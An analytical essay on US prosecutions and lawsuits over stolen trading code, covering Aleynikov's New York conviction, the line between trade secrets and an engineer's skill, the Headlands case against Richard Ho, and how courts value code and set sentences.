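The most serious objection to Aleynikov's conviction is that the courts stretched an obscure old law to convict one man. In 2015 Conviser found only three reported decisions on convictions under the section, which was then 48 years old. Prosecutors had brought five cases since 2010, all in Manhattan, and had won only one conviction besides Aleynikov's.

Even prosecutors seemed to overlook the offence. In a September 2013 report, a task force of New York's district attorneys gave the example of a bank programmer who copies a trading system for a competitor. It concluded that he would face only charges of unlawful duplication or computer trespass. It did not mention unlawful use of secret scientific material, although the Manhattan District Attorney had charged Aleynikov with that offence a year earlier.

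Conviser also relied on the rule of lenity. Five federal judges had treated Aleynikov's upload as intangible, and Conviser thought their view was at least plausible, so he concluded that Aleynikov should have the benefit of the doubt. Neither higher court mentioned lenity. New York's Penal Law requires judges to read its provisions by the "fair import" of their words and not strictly against the prosecution. But the Court of Appeals had used lenity in 2014 to clear a man of unauthorised computer use, so it should have explained why the rule did not help Aleynikov.

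A court had applied the same section to an insider's electronic copy 23 years before Aleynikov's upload, which is a good reply to the claim that the courts invented a new use for the law. In *People v. Russo*, Copertino (1986) refused to dismiss a case against Frank Russo, a systems director at a Long Island hospital. Prosecutors alleged that in 1981 Russo had electronically copied a hospital program worth more than $300,000 so that his own company could sell features of it to another hospital. Copertino held that a computer program could be secret scientific material and that the section gave fair warning. He did not decide what "tangible" meant, so his ruling could not settle Aleynikov's case.

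The defence argued that New York would not have needed to pass its first computer-crime laws in 1986 if the 1967 law already covered copied data. Fahey admitted that some of the legislative papers supported this. But the state's attorney general wrote at the time that the new laws would "eliminate any doubt", which suggests that they overlapped with the old one. On balance, the conviction does not stretch the section's wording very far. Aleynikov may never have heard of the section, but anyone who read it in 2009 would have found electronic copying among the methods it names. The NSPA contained no comparable warning about uploading a secret.

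New York has not changed the wording since. FindLaw's *Unlawful use of secret scientific material*, current to January 1, 2026, has the same text that the Court of Appeals interpreted. A bill that the State Senate passed in June 2015 would have changed the larceny laws instead. For computer data, it would have defined "appropriate" to include obtaining the data in a way that let a person use it for economic gain. Conviser thought an upload like Aleynikov's could then have been first-degree larceny, a much more serious felony. The State Assembly had not acted on the bill when he wrote, and in August 2018 he noted that efforts to change the law had not succeeded. By then prosecutors had less need for a new law, because the Court of Appeals had held that the existing statute on secret scientific material covered electronic copies.

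## What is secret, what is skill, and how copying is proved

Aleynikov never disputed in the New York courts that Goldman's code was secret, so the judges could focus on the copy he made. Other defendants have said that their former employer's methods were common knowledge, or that they wrote the disputed code themselves. Every engineer who changes jobs takes something useful along, and courts must decide how much of it belongs to the former employer.

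### Files, memory, strategy and skill

An employer's case is clearest when an engineer has copied files. An engineer who copies source code without permission usually can't defend himself by saying he wrote it, because employers normally own what their programmers write for them. He can still argue that the code wasn't a trade secret because it was public or had no value to a competitor.

In most US states, remembering a trade secret does not give someone the right to use it, though people often assume it does. An Illinois appeals court held in 1995, in a case about a tool seller's customer list, that memorising a secret can be misappropriation, the civil-law term for wrongly acquiring, using or disclosing one. Otherwise an employee with a good memory could lawfully take what a colleague had to write down. The EEA probably covers memorised secrets too, since section 1832 lists "communicates"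 and "conveys" among the forbidden acts, but prosecutors would find such a case hard to prove without a written copy. Neither the NSPA nor New York's law on secret scientific material covers a secret that is only memorised.

Knowledge of a strategy causes the most disagreement. A trader who can't recall any code may still know which securities the firm trades, what predicts their prices and which ideas it tried and dropped. Some of this is too general to be secret, such as the well-known idea that rising shares tend to keep rising. But perhaps only one firm knows the inputs and thresholds that make that idea profitable in a particular market. Ernest Chan, a veteran quantitative trader, told Dolmetsch (2025), in *Quant Firm's $1 Billion Code Is Focus of Rare Criminal Case*, that quants often "just take the concept" and that nobody can stop them from using what is in their minds. A court can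 in fact order someone to stop using a specific secret idea, but firms probably can't detect such use.

General skill belongs to the engineer, including knowing how to write fast programs, how exchanges behave and how to tell a real pattern from a coincidence. A House report on the Economic Espionage Act said that prosecutors should not use the law against people who take general knowledge and skills to a new employer. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can't keep someone out of a job merely because of what they know.

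Courts disagree about cases near the line between secret and skill. In 1995 the Seventh Circuit in Chicago upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker for several months, reasoning that he could hardly do the job without relying on PepsiCo's plans. California's courts reject that reasoning. A trader who joins a competitor may therefore face a greater risk of such an order in Chicago than in San Francisco.

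Employers can't avoid the problem by describing their secrets broadly. In the recent software case in which the Seventh Circuit rejected a description of a program's functions, the owner's trade-secret claim failed. The owner then tried to claim compensation for misuse of "other proprietary information," according to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that acted in the case. The trial judge excluded this theory because the owner raised it too late, and the appeals court agreed. That ruling was procedural, but the case shows the danger of going to court without first deciding which parts of a program are secret.

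### Free software inside a secret system

Open-source software makes that decision harder, because a private trading system may contain thousands of lines that anyone can download. Aleynikov told the FBI that he wanted the open-source files. The writer Michael Lewis presented the best-known version of this defence in a 2013 *Vanity Fair* article and returned to the case in his book *Flash Boys*.

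In Lewis's account, Goldman used open-source software constantly but gave nothing back. Aleynikov once asked to release a component he had built from open-source parts, and his manager told him it now belonged to Goldman. At the federal trial, his lawyer showed the jury an open-source file beside Goldman's nearly identical version, which carried the firm's own notice in place of the original licence.

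Lewis doubted that the jurors knew enough about programming or high-frequency trading to judge the case, so he invited a group of people who understood both to question Aleynikov over dinner in New York. They believed Aleynikov. They thought that pieces of Goldman's large, ageing system would be of little use to a start-up designing its own, and that a programmer might keep such code much as he would keep old notes.

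The diners knew the industry, so their view of what programmers commonly did deserves some weight. Their view of the code's usefulness has held up less well. They heard Aleynikov's side two years before the state trial, where Kumar, the designer of Goldman's order book builder, testified to recognising its design in the software at Teza. Aleynikov had found that component useful enough to put it in his new employer's account.

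The dispute about licences also gives Aleynikov only limited help. If Goldman put its own notice on a public file, the file was still public, and taking it was not theft of a secret. But Goldman's unpublished changes to such a file could be secret. The GNU General Public License, one of the most widely used open-source licences, requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code. A firm that runs a modified program only on its own machines has not distributed it. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the licence, accepts that a company can treat an unpublished version as a trade secret and that the licence doesn't entitle a thief to publish it.

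Firms also argue that a combination of public parts can be a secret. The Second Circuit accepted this in 1965 and applied it to software in 1990, in a case about a set of programs for banks. Other programmers knew how to write the individual components, but the court held that the way the company had made them work together was a secret. Goldman's order book builder could qualify too. Someone might find a public library for storing lists and a published description of an exchange's messages, and still need a year and a half to design something fast and reliable enough.

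The combination argument needs limits, because every program combines instructions that programmers already know. The owner has to identify the combination and show that competitors don't know it and that the defendant took it. An engineer who copies only the public components has not taken the design that connects them. Aleynikov's upload included open-source files, but it also included much of the infrastructure that Goldman's programmers had built around them, so the open-source files are a weak defence to the upload as a whole.

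### A strategy without files

In April 2024, the New York trading firm Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two of its own former traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, who had left for Millennium that February. The suit was over a trading strategy, not code. The *Amended Complaint* combined a trade-secret claim with claims for breach of contract, interference with contracts, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Jane Street alleged that the traders knew the strategy and had begun using it at Millennium, so it did not need to show that they had taken files.

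At a hearing that month, it emerged that the strategy involved options in India and had earned about $1 billion in 2023. Jane Street said its profits from the strategy had fallen by about half after the traders started at Millennium. The defendants denied using any secret and argued the traders were relying on their own skill and ideas that others in the market knew.

The fall in profits is some evidence of copying, but it isn't proof. Two competitors using the same signal will take trades from each other, so copying would reduce profits in this way. Two very good traders entering the same market with their own method might also have caused the fall. To decide between these explanations, a court would have had to compare Millennium's trading rules with those Jane Street had used, and then find out how many other firms were using similar ones.

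Judge Paul Engelmayer refused to order an immediate halt to Millennium's trading, and the parties settled in December 2024 without disclosing the terms. No court decided how much of a successful strategy two experienced traders may rebuild from what they know.

### Headlands and One R Squared

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan have a stronger kind of evidence against Richard Ho, a former trader at Headlands Technologies, because they can compare two sets of source code directly. Ho denies stealing anything. His case is the fullest test so far of how to distinguish a firm's secrets from a programmer's own work.

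Three former Citadel executives founded Chicago-based Headlands in 2010. Ho, a Cambridge computer science graduate, joined in July 2019 as a researcher and developer, earning more than $1 million a year. Headlands says he played an important role in its expansion into China and other markets, where he arranged connections with exchanges and brokers.

Headlands builds its models from "atoms", small functions that each do one specific job. An "alpha" combines several atoms into a model that predicts prices from live data. In an invented example from Headlands' lawsuit, quoted by Dolmetsch, futures on precious metals whose names begin with P usually fall on Tuesdays at 2:30 p.m. and rise again at 2:32. An alpha that used atoms to detect this pattern would have the system sell platinum and palladium contracts at 2:29 and buy them back at 2:31, when they should be cheaper.

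Anyone with the price records could find that pattern, and the arithmetic in each atom might be ordinary. But a competitor would not know that this particular combination worked, and Headlands might have learned this only after testing many that failed. If atoms and alphas are secrets, many are probably secrets of this kind.

Headlands sued Ho in Chicago in 2023. It alleged that he had secretly started his own trading firm, One R Squared, in the spring of 2021 and taken atoms and alphas "on a massive scale" before leaving Headlands that August. Headlands also alleged that he then recruited several of its other employees.

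The suit also accused Tower Research Capital, the firm that had tried to hire Agrawal in 2009, of backing Ho. Ho had worked at Tower from 2012 to 2015. Headlands claimed that Tower put $15 million into One R Squared in return for strategies that it "knew or should have known" would come from Headlands' work. It also alleged that Tower's fast trading platform let One R Squared make the same trades first, which cost Headlands tens of millions of dollars a month. Headlands did not name Tower as a defendant, because both firms belong to the Chicago exchange operator CME, which requires its members to arbitrate disputes.

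In a March 2024 court filing, Tower described One R Squared as a "third-party service provider" that had lent Tower two employees. It said Headlands had offered no evidence that Tower's own source code contained any of Headlands' code. Even if so, Tower could have profited from One R Squared's trades without having Headlands' code in its own systems. Tower also objected to questions about the two employees' trading, arguing that a competitor who saw the answers could destroy the value of Tower's secrets "almost instantly".

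A judge dismissed part of the lawsuit in 2024 but let Headlands file a revised version. The lawsuit is on hold until the criminal case ends.

### From lawsuit to indictment

Prosecutors unsealed the indictment on January 8, 2025, after Ho's arrest in Los Angeles. It charged him with theft and attempted theft of trade secrets under the EEA. Legal Newsline's *Trader charged with stealing trade secrets from former employer* (2025) reported that prosecutors alleged he used Headlands' source code to develop One R Squared's and lied to Headlands about his plans when he left. They also said he told his staff to delete internal messages about the origins of the firm's code, and that the staff did not obey. Ho pleaded not guilty. He was released on a $1 million bond after agreeing that One R Squared would not trade while the case was pending.

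According to the indictment, quoted in Investment Executive's *Quant trader accused of stealing code*, Ho was able to launch his firm so quickly because of the theft. One R Squared started trading in Chinese markets in the spring of 2022, about a year after Ho founded it. Court documents in the Aleynikov case gave two years for a newcomer. But Ho had already written trading code for years, and he allegedly had the backing of Tower's money and platform, so his fast start is only weak evidence of copying.

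Ho's lawyer, David Meister, said prosecutors had "repackaged" a civil suit as a crime. The criminal charge does closely follow Headlands' allegations. Aloke Chakravarty, a former federal prosecutor, told Dolmetsch that the growing number of lawsuits between trading firms may have encouraged prosecutors to draw "clear criminal lines" for quants. Prosecutors did not accuse Tower of wrongdoing.

### Telling the defendant what he stole

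Ho's lawyers said they could not defend him without knowing exactly which code was supposed to be secret. A defendant accused of stealing a television knows which television prosecutors mean, but here the defense had to know which function was at issue before it could show that the function came from a textbook or that Ho wrote it himself.

At a hearing on September 12, 2025, prosecutors said they had seized 15 terabytes of data from One R Squared's Amazon cloud account. Ho's lawyer replied that Ho said he had written the source code, and that the government had produced only 61 "snippets", according to notes by Lee (2025), in *Quant Prosecuted for Stealing Source Code from Headlands Has SDNY Trial Set*. The gap between 61 snippets and 15 terabytes means little, because source code takes up very little space and most of a trading firm's storage probably holds market data and records. A few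 short fragments could include the firm's most valuable signals.

Ho also subpoenaed records from Headlands. In November 2025, prosecutors tried to block his subpoenas, arguing that they failed the test from *United States v. Nixon*, which requires a defendant to request specific, relevant and admissible material. On January 8, 2026, the court ruled that his subpoena to Headlands was enforceable, according to Law360's *USA v. HO*.

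Ho's lawyers argued that the indictment described the code too vaguely to be constitutional. On June 1, Judge Jeannette Vargas refused to dismiss it, as Bloomberg Law's *Quant Fails to Get $1 Billion Source-Code Theft Charge Tossed* (2026) reported, but she ordered prosecutors to give Ho information about the source code they said he had stolen. In August she denied his request for a bill of particulars, a formal statement of the details of a charge, partly because she thought the indictment was detailed enough.

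This is a reasonable compromise. An indictment is public, so printing the code in it would destroy the secret the prosecution is meant to protect. The defendant still has to see the code early enough before trial for his own experts to look for it elsewhere.

### How matching choices can show copying

Goldman's backup contained the commands Aleynikov had used to send its files, and Agrawal admitted taking his bank's printouts. In a dispute between drug companies, an Illinois federal judge ruled in May 2026 that such direct evidence of misappropriation is rare. Chicago IP Litigation's *Suspicious downloads personal email forwarding and lies to investigators sufficient to plead* (2026) reports that he let claims go ahead partly because an employee had allegedly renamed confidential documents in secret. The judge was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, and a criminal jury needs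 far stronger proof to convict.

Ho's alleged lies are similar evidence. They suggest that he had something to hide, but an employee who is secretly setting up a competitor has a reason to lie even if he writes all its code himself. The alleged order to delete the source code history is more serious. Programmers normally keep a record of each change to a program, with its date and author. Code written from scratch tends to grow through drafts and corrections, while copied code may appear all at once in nearly finished form. A developer wrongly accused of copying would therefore want to keep that record.

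Prosecutors also relied on a comparison of the two firms' programs. The comparison was harder than a search for identical text because Ho had allegedly made cosmetic and formatting changes to hide what he took. A programmer can rename every variable and rearrange the spacing in an afternoon without changing what the program does. An examiner therefore has to look for similarities that remain after such changes, especially choices that had no practical reason to match.

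The main public account of the comparison comes from condensed courtroom notes in *Extra* by Lee (2026), who runs the news site Inner City Press. On September 2, 2026, Vargas held a hearing to decide whether the experts' methods and qualifications were good enough for a jury to hear from them. Lena Lowenstine, an FBI computer specialist who had previously analysed software at the National Security Agency, had compared files from Headlands and One R Squared. She looked at keywords, names and other specific elements, and likened the two programs to textbooks with the same chapters and sections, and the same meaning in each sentence.

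One of Lowenstine's examples concerned the fraction one third. Its decimal form, 0.333…, never ends, so a programmer who types it as a decimal has to choose where to stop. Both programs stopped after 15 threes. Lowenstine said the developers' choices matched exactly 32 times, and concluded that One R Squared's code derived from Headlands'.

Matching arbitrary choices are much better evidence of copying than similarities that the task requires. Two competent programs for reading the same exchange's messages have to read the same fields, so that similarity proves almost nothing. When a choice is arbitrary, with two equally good options, two programmers who haven't seen each other's work will agree half the time. If they face 32 such choices, each independent of the others, the chance that they agree on all of them is one in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. Only a common source easily explains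 such a long run of matches.

That calculation assumes that the choices are arbitrary and independent, but the example of one third shows that they may not be. Computers usually store decimal numbers in a format that reliably preserves 15 significant digits, and some common software, including Excel, displays no more. Stopping at 15 threes may therefore be a habit that many programmers share. If two programmers working separately would agree on each choice nine times out of ten, the chance of 32 matches in a row rises to about one in 29, which is far too high to prove copying beyond reasonable doubt.

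Ho wrote code at Headlands for two years, so some of the files in the comparison may have been his own work. A programmer might, out of habit, name things and round numbers the same way at his next firm without opening an old file. Matching choices would then show only that the two programs had the same author. This explanation becomes less plausible as the matches become longer and more detailed, and it fails for any Headlands file that a colleague wrote.

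Lowenstine said that Headlands selected the files she examined and a prosecutor gave them to her, which raises a further doubt. An owner has to point out what it thinks is missing, but it will pick the files that look most alike. Among a thousand choices between two options, an examiner should expect about 500 matches by chance. The jury would therefore need to know how many choices differed, and whether Lowenstine compared whole files or only the parts that matched. Her comparison with two textbooks suggests that the similarity ran through whole files, which would largely resolve the doubt.

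Copyright law has a useful procedure for such comparisons. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 case, a programmer had brought source code from his old employer to Altai, a competitor, and used it to write about 30 percent of a new program. Altai later locked the copied code away and had other programmers rewrite the program without it. The Second Circuit said that a court should first set aside the parts that come from the public domain or are dictated by efficiency or outside requirements, and compare only what is left. It found that the rewritten version did not infringe copyright, but sent the trade-secret claim back to be reconsidered. A documented rewrite by people who have never seen the original is among the best evidence of independent work, but a founder who has just left the other firm can't easily offer such evidence for code he writes himself.

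### Whether other firms use the same code

Proof of copying would not be enough to convict Ho of a completed theft, because the code must also have been secret. Meister planned to argue that atoms and alphas were not trade secrets. He also said any value they had was brief, and compared trading code to an open can of Coke that "quickly goes stale", unlike the secret recipe for the drink. That point is more about the code's worth than its secrecy. A signal that earns money for only six months still has value during those months, and Ho allegedly took the code while working at Headlands.

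The argument that other firms use the same methods is more dangerous to the prosecution. Vargas described the main issue at the September hearings as whether the code was unique or used by 20 or so other firms. Since the federal definition changed in 2016, it matters what people who could profit from the information already know. If 20 competing firms use an atom, Headlands gains little from keeping it from a twenty-first. But the defence would have to prove this for the particular code in the case, and even then, Headlands might have combined common atoms into alphas that nobody else had.

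Lowenstine was not well placed to answer this. She had no education in financial markets, and when Ho's lawyer asked about high-frequency trading, she said she did not know what it was. An expert doesn't need to know the industry to see that two programs match, but does need to know it to say whether they match because one came from the other or because everybody writes that function the same way. Vargas told the lawyers she had concerns about Lowenstine's qualifications.

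The defence's expert, Professor Mark Hendricks, had the opposite difficulty. He could speak about the industry, but according to Lee he had problems with his confidentiality agreements. Vargas wanted to know which code he had seen in a textbook, and which textbook. She warned that she would not allow his testimony unless he went through the material file by file.

Her demand was fair, because a general claim that "everyone does this" is as hard to test as a firm's general claim that all its code is secret. But the demand is unusually hard to meet in this business. Most people who know what 20 trading firms have in common learned it by working for them, and promised each one not to disclose it. A method could be routine throughout the industry without any published example that a defendant could show to a jury.

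Keri Axel, another former federal prosecutor, thought the case against Ho seemed strong but told Dolmetsch that jurors could well agree with Ho about the atoms and alphas. The charge of attempted theft gives prosecutors some protection against that. In a 1998 case about the cancer drug Taxol, a federal appeals court held that a person who believes information is a trade secret can be guilty of attempting to steal it even if it isn't one. Under that ruling, evidence that Ho disguised the code and tried to have its history deleted could matter even if some of the atoms were common.

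### A partly closed courtroom

A lawsuit over a trade secret can expose it. Jane Street's suit against Millennium revealed that its strategy involved Indian options, and the news reached competitors and, eventually, India's market regulator. In July 2025 the regulator accused Jane Street of market manipulation, which the firm denies, and temporarily barred it from trading in India. The regulator said that press reports about the lawsuit had partly prompted its inquiry.

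The EEA requires judges to protect trade secrets during a prosecution, and since 2016 it has allowed the owner to explain under seal why information should stay confidential. Prosecutors in Ho's case asked Vargas in August 2026 to close the courtroom for parts of the expert hearings and the trial. Ho's lawyers opposed this, and Lee filed an objection as a member of the press. The Constitution gives a defendant the right to a public trial and the public a right to attend. Ho also had a practical reason to object, because jurors who see the courtroom cleared whenever code appears on a screen may conclude that the code must be secret, which is one of the things they are supposed to decide.

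On September 1 Vargas authorised a limited closure and promised to keep it as narrow as she reasonably could. At the hearing the next day, lawyers referred to the code indirectly and she let prosecutors seal the files. When the private screens failed, the prosecutor asked for spectators to move to the empty jury box, where they could not see the display. This would not work at a jury trial, because jurors would be in those seats.

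These arrangements let the public hear the experts' conclusions but not check them. A reader of Lee's notes can follow the argument about 15 threes but can't tell what the other matches were, or how ordinary they would look to another programmer. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable if trade-secret owners are to come forward at all, but other engineers will learn less from the case about what they may safely reuse.

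The trial had been due to begin on September 14. Law360's *Quantitative Trader's Trade Secret Trial Pushed To November* reported that Vargas postponed it because the court and the lawyers needed more time to argue over whether a defence witness could testify. On November 5, Ho's side told the jury that he had used no secret recipe at his new firm, according to Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial*. No later stage of the case, including a verdict, had been reported by early December 2026.

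## How courts valued the code and set punishments

A federal judge who sentences someone for taking trading code has to estimate the loss in dollars, because the sentencing guidelines tie the recommended prison term to it. This is hard when the firm still has its code and has lost no trades. Orrick's *Proving “Loss” Under the Economic Espionage Act* (2016) noted that cases with no actual loss are not uncommon, and that courts have valued stolen secrets in different ways.

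### Five ways to value the same code

Yihao Pu copied Company A's trading strategies and infrastructure in March 2010. He never used them, and the firm carried on trading as before. The theft is a useful example because the firm sold some of the same code that year.

| Measure | What it counts | Company A's code |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | What the owner spent on creating the code, mainly staff pay | $2,192,250, or $2,643,149 with overheads |
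| Profit | What the code earns for its owner | Prosecutors gave no figure |
| Actual loss | What the theft cost the owner | $0 |
| Thief's gain | What the thief made from the code | $0 |
| Market price | What a buyer would pay | $6 million in cash and $10 million in later payments, for the infrastructure alone |

The buyer agreed to pay about seven times what the strategies and infrastructure had cost to develop. Nobody seems to have known at the time of the sale that Pu had a copy.

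Prosecutors favor development cost because a firm can calculate it from its payroll. But it is a poor measure of value, because a team can spend years on a strategy that never makes money or find a good signal in a week. Profit is closer to what a competitor wants, but the owner still earns it after the theft. Market price is also an imperfect measure, because a buyer will pay more for a legal copy with help running it than for stolen files.

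Actual loss is the most direct measure of harm, but it can depend on luck. In its sentencing memorandum, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that Company A and Citadel had lost nothing only because Pu was arrested before he could bring his plan to market.

### How loss becomes months in prison

The guidelines give every offence a level. Trade-secret theft starts at 6, and the judge adds levels for the loss and for conduct such as destroying evidence. The final level and the defendant's criminal record determine a recommended range of months in prison. Judges must calculate the range, but since 2005 they have been free to sentence outside it.

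The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the dollar thresholds for inflation. The new table had an effective date of November 1, 2026, and such amendments take effect unless Congress blocks them.

| Loss of more than | Levels added | Loss of more than | Levels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | 2 | $5 million | 18 |
| $20,000 | 4 | $15 million | 20 |
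| $55,000 | 6 | $35 million | 22 |
| $150,000 | 8 | $90 million | 24 |
| $200,000 | 10 | $200 million | 26 |
| $350,000 | 12 | $350 million | 28 |
| $750,000 | 14 | $750 million | 30 |
| $2 million | 16 | | |

For a first offender with no other adjustments, the sentencing range for the theft from Company A depends on how the court measures the loss. A loss of zero leaves the theft at offense level 6, which has a range of zero to six months. Using the development cost adds 16 levels and gives 41 to 51 months. Using the sale price adds 20 levels and gives 63 to 78 months.

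The guidelines define loss as the greater of actual loss and intended loss. Since 2015, intended loss has meant the financial harm that the defendant "purposely sought to inflict", even if that harm was unlikely or impossible. In 2024 the Commission moved the definition from its commentary into the guideline itself, after a federal appeals court held that the word "loss" alone meant only actual loss. A judge may use the defendant's gain instead, but only if there was a loss that cannot reasonably be calculated.

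A defendant can be convicted under Section 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act if he knew the owner would be harmed, but intended loss includes only harm he meant to cause. An engineer who keeps his old employer's code in case it proves useful might therefore be guilty and have an intended loss of zero.

### United States v. Pu

Pu pleaded guilty to one trade-secret count for each employer. Everyone agreed that neither firm had suffered an actual loss, but at his sentencing in January 2015 the parties disputed what he had intended.

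Prosecutors and the probation officer, who prepares a report for the judge, valued the code by its development cost. They put Company A's code at $2,192,250 and Citadel's files at $10,102,647, for a total of $12,294,897. Prosecutors accepted that Citadel had not lost the wages it paid its employees, but argued that Pu had meant to obtain the results of their work without paying for it and had put its value at risk.

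The defence first disputed the Citadel figure because some $10 million of it was the cost of writing the algorithms behind Citadel's signals, and Pu had taken only numbers that those algorithms produced. His lawyers pointed out in *Yihao Ben Pu's Submission in Aid of Sentencing* (Flachsbart, Gurland and O'Brien, 2014) that Company A had counted only source code that someone could use outside its own systems. Even the probation officer had asked why Citadel's data was supposedly worth four times as much as Company A's source code.

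Pu's expert, Brett Holleman, a former head of global trading at Fortress Investment Group, said the numbers Pu copied lost their value within microseconds. He found that Pu's computers held none of the statistical work needed to reconstruct the algorithms, and he saw no sign that Pu had looked into buying high-frequency trading hardware. Holleman was probably too dismissive of the data. Citadel had reasons to exaggerate, but it reasonably feared that a competitor could learn from a large collection of past outputs, even if each number was useless for trading by the time Pu copied it.

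Three small files written by Sahil Uppal, Pu's colleague, show how loose the estimates were. Citadel valued them at $102,647, exactly half of the $205,294 it had paid Uppal during his whole employment. Uppal estimated that he had spent no more than 1 percent of one year on them, so the defence valued them at less than $2,052.94. Both sides used the same method, but their figures differed by a factor of 50.

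Judge Charles Norgle adopted the $12 million figure, which added 20 levels to Pu's starting offense level of 6 under the table then in force. Pu received another 6 levels for using special skills and sophisticated means and for obstructing justice, and 3 levels came off for his guilty plea. His final level of 29 carried a range of 87 to 108 months. Norgle thought this range overstated the seriousness of the crime and sentenced Pu to 36 months, partly because he saw no solid evidence of "some grander scheme".

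In February 2016 the Seventh Circuit threw out the sentence. Judge Williams (2016), in *United States v. Yihao Pu*, accepted for the sake of argument that the secrets had cost $12 million to develop. But prosecutors had to show that Pu more likely than not intended his employers to lose that much, and she found no evidence that he intended them to lose anything. Norgle's own finding that there was no larger plan was evidence against such intent.

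Williams compared the case to stealing a credit card with a $20,000 limit. If the police catch the thief before he spends anything, the actual loss is zero, but the intended loss can still be $20,000 if evidence shows that he planned to spend up to the limit. Prosecutors had no similar explanation of how Pu's copying would have cost the two firms $12 million.

The prosecution's best reply was Pu's admission in his plea agreement that he knew his theft would injure both firms. He had also traded on Citadel's data, which is hard to reconcile with private study. That supports some intended loss, since anyone who trades on a firm's signals competes for its profits, but not $12 million, because Citadel would still have had its algorithms however well Pu's trades had gone.

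The ruling leaves open the use of development cost in some cases. If an engineer planned to sell a signal to all of the owner's competitors, he could expect to destroy most of its value, and the cost of finding a replacement might then be a fair estimate of the harm. The judge would still need evidence of the plan.

The Seventh Circuit also set aside an order that Pu pay Citadel $759,649.55 in restitution for the cost of its internal investigation. Citadel had paid lawyers for 323.7 hours and computer analysts for 1,818.8 hours, all within about a month, but its letter to the court did not explain what each of them had done. In 2018 the Supreme Court went further and held in *Lagos v. United States* that the restitution law prosecutors had relied on does not cover a company's private investigation. A firm in Citadel's position would now probably have to seek most of that money in a civil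 suit.

Prosecutors did not ask the Seventh Circuit to reconsider its decision to vacate Pu's sentence (Law360, *No Redo In Ex-Citadel Analyst's Vacated Sentence, Gov't Says*). On May 5, 2016, the trial court refused Pu's request for immediate release and ordered six more months in prison (Corso, 2016, *Ex-Citadel Analyst's Prison Term Halved In Secrets Row*). His total term fell from 36 months to about 18. With a loss of zero and the other adjustments unchanged, the sentencing guidelines would have recommended 12 to 18 months.

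Other appeals courts have looked closely at intended loss. In *United States v. You* (2023), Judge Boggs upheld a chemical engineer's conviction but vacated her sentence after she challenged the trial judge's estimate of intended loss. In another case, prosecutors wanted ten years for Yu Xue and seven for Tao Li, two former GSK researchers who took secrets about possible cancer drugs. Xue served eight months and Li 59 days. The appeal judges let those sentences stand because the researchers had not meant to harm the company financially, according to *In GSK trade secrets case, appeals court backs short sentences* in Journal for Clinical Studies.

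### The sentences

Most people sentenced for taking trading code received three years or less. One of them was David Newman, a trader at WH Trading in Chicago. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois, he downloaded more than 400,000 files to thumb drives over five months in 2013 and 2014, intending to compete with his employer through his own firm.

| Defendant | Prison term | Restitution or fine | Time served and later changes |
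|---|---|---|---|
| Aleynikov, federal court | 97 months | $12,500 fine | About a year, until the Second Circuit ordered his acquittal |
| Aleynikov, New York court | Time served | – | No further time in prison |
| Agrawal | 36 months | – | Lost his appeal in 2013 |
| Pu | 36 months, later cut to about 18 | $759,649.55, which the appeal court set aside | About a year before the new sentence, which added six months |
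| Uppal | None; three years' probation | Jointly liable with Pu for the original sum | – |
| Newman | A year and a day | – | – |

The extra day in Newman's sentence probably helped him, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only if their term is longer than a year.

Aleynikov's federal sentence was by far the longest, although Agrawal had done more to help a competitor and had taken code repeatedly. Two judges in the same courthouse sentenced them within weeks of each other. Probation officials had suggested 24 months for Aleynikov, but Judge Cote gave him 97. Judge Rakoff gave Agrawal 36 months when the guidelines recommended 63 to 78. The facts of the two thefts do not explain such a large difference, and the judges' views of the guidelines probably influenced the sentences as much as the code did.

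Goldman's actual loss can't explain Aleynikov's prison term. Soon after Aleynikov was arrested, the bank's finance chief told investors that any losses from the theft would be immaterial.

Pu's lawyers cited sentences from other trade-secret cases to argue that 87 months would be far too long by comparison. An engineer whom agents stopped at an airport with thousands of Motorola documents and a one-way ticket to China received 48 months. A man who tried to sell secrets about the US Navy's drones for $400,000 received three months. All of these defendants had gone to trial, while Pu had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors answered that Pu had stolen from two employers and that six of the seven cited sentences were below the guidelines.

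### Headlands' $1 billion

Headlands says it spent more than $1 billion developing the atoms and alphas that Richard Ho denies stealing. That is about 100 times the development cost that Citadel claimed for the files Pu took. Using $1 billion as the loss would add 30 offense levels and give a first offender a sentencing range of 188 to 235 months, well above the ten-year maximum Ho faces.

The figure has the same weakness as the one in Pu's case, because Headlands still has its code. It also seems to cover the firm's whole collection, including work that may have stopped making money years ago. After a conviction, prosecutors would have to show which parts Ho took and that he meant to cause a loss of that size.

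They may not need the $1 billion, because Dolmetsch reports that Headlands claims to have lost tens of millions of dollars a month in profit. At $20 million a month, the actual loss over a year would be $240 million. That adds 26 levels and gives a range of 121 to 151 months, also above the maximum. If Headlands could prove those losses, Ho could not use Pu's defence that nobody lost anything.

Headlands would have difficulty proving lost profits because, like Jane Street, it would have to separate the effect of copying from other causes of a fall in profits. If the signals were going stale anyway, as Ho's lawyer argues, the theft cost Headlands only the profits it would have made before they went stale.

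### Costs outside the sentence

Aleynikov spent about a year in prison for conduct that the Second Circuit held did not violate either federal law. By the time the court published its reasons, he was divorced and had lost his savings. In September 2012 he rejected an offer from New York prosecutors to plead guilty to one count and serve no more time. Six years later, a judge sentenced him to time served on one conviction.

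Aleynikov also tried to make Goldman pay his legal fees. The parent company's bylaws promised to cover the legal costs of officers at its subsidiaries, and his title had been vice president. Such promises are common and can require a company to pay for an officer's defence before a court decides whether he is guilty. Goldman argued that it gave the title to thousands of employees and that the title did not make them officers.

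A federal judge in New Jersey ruled in 2013 that Goldman, which had reported Aleynikov to the FBI, had to pay his defence costs in the state case as they arose. The Third Circuit overturned that decision 2–1 in September 2014 because it found the word "officer" ambiguous. Aleynikov sued again in Delaware, where Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled for Goldman in 2016.

Aleynikov also sued the FBI agents for malicious prosecution. A judge dismissed the part of the claim about the federal case, finding that the agents had good reason to think he had broken the two federal laws, although Justice Zweibel had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the arrest.

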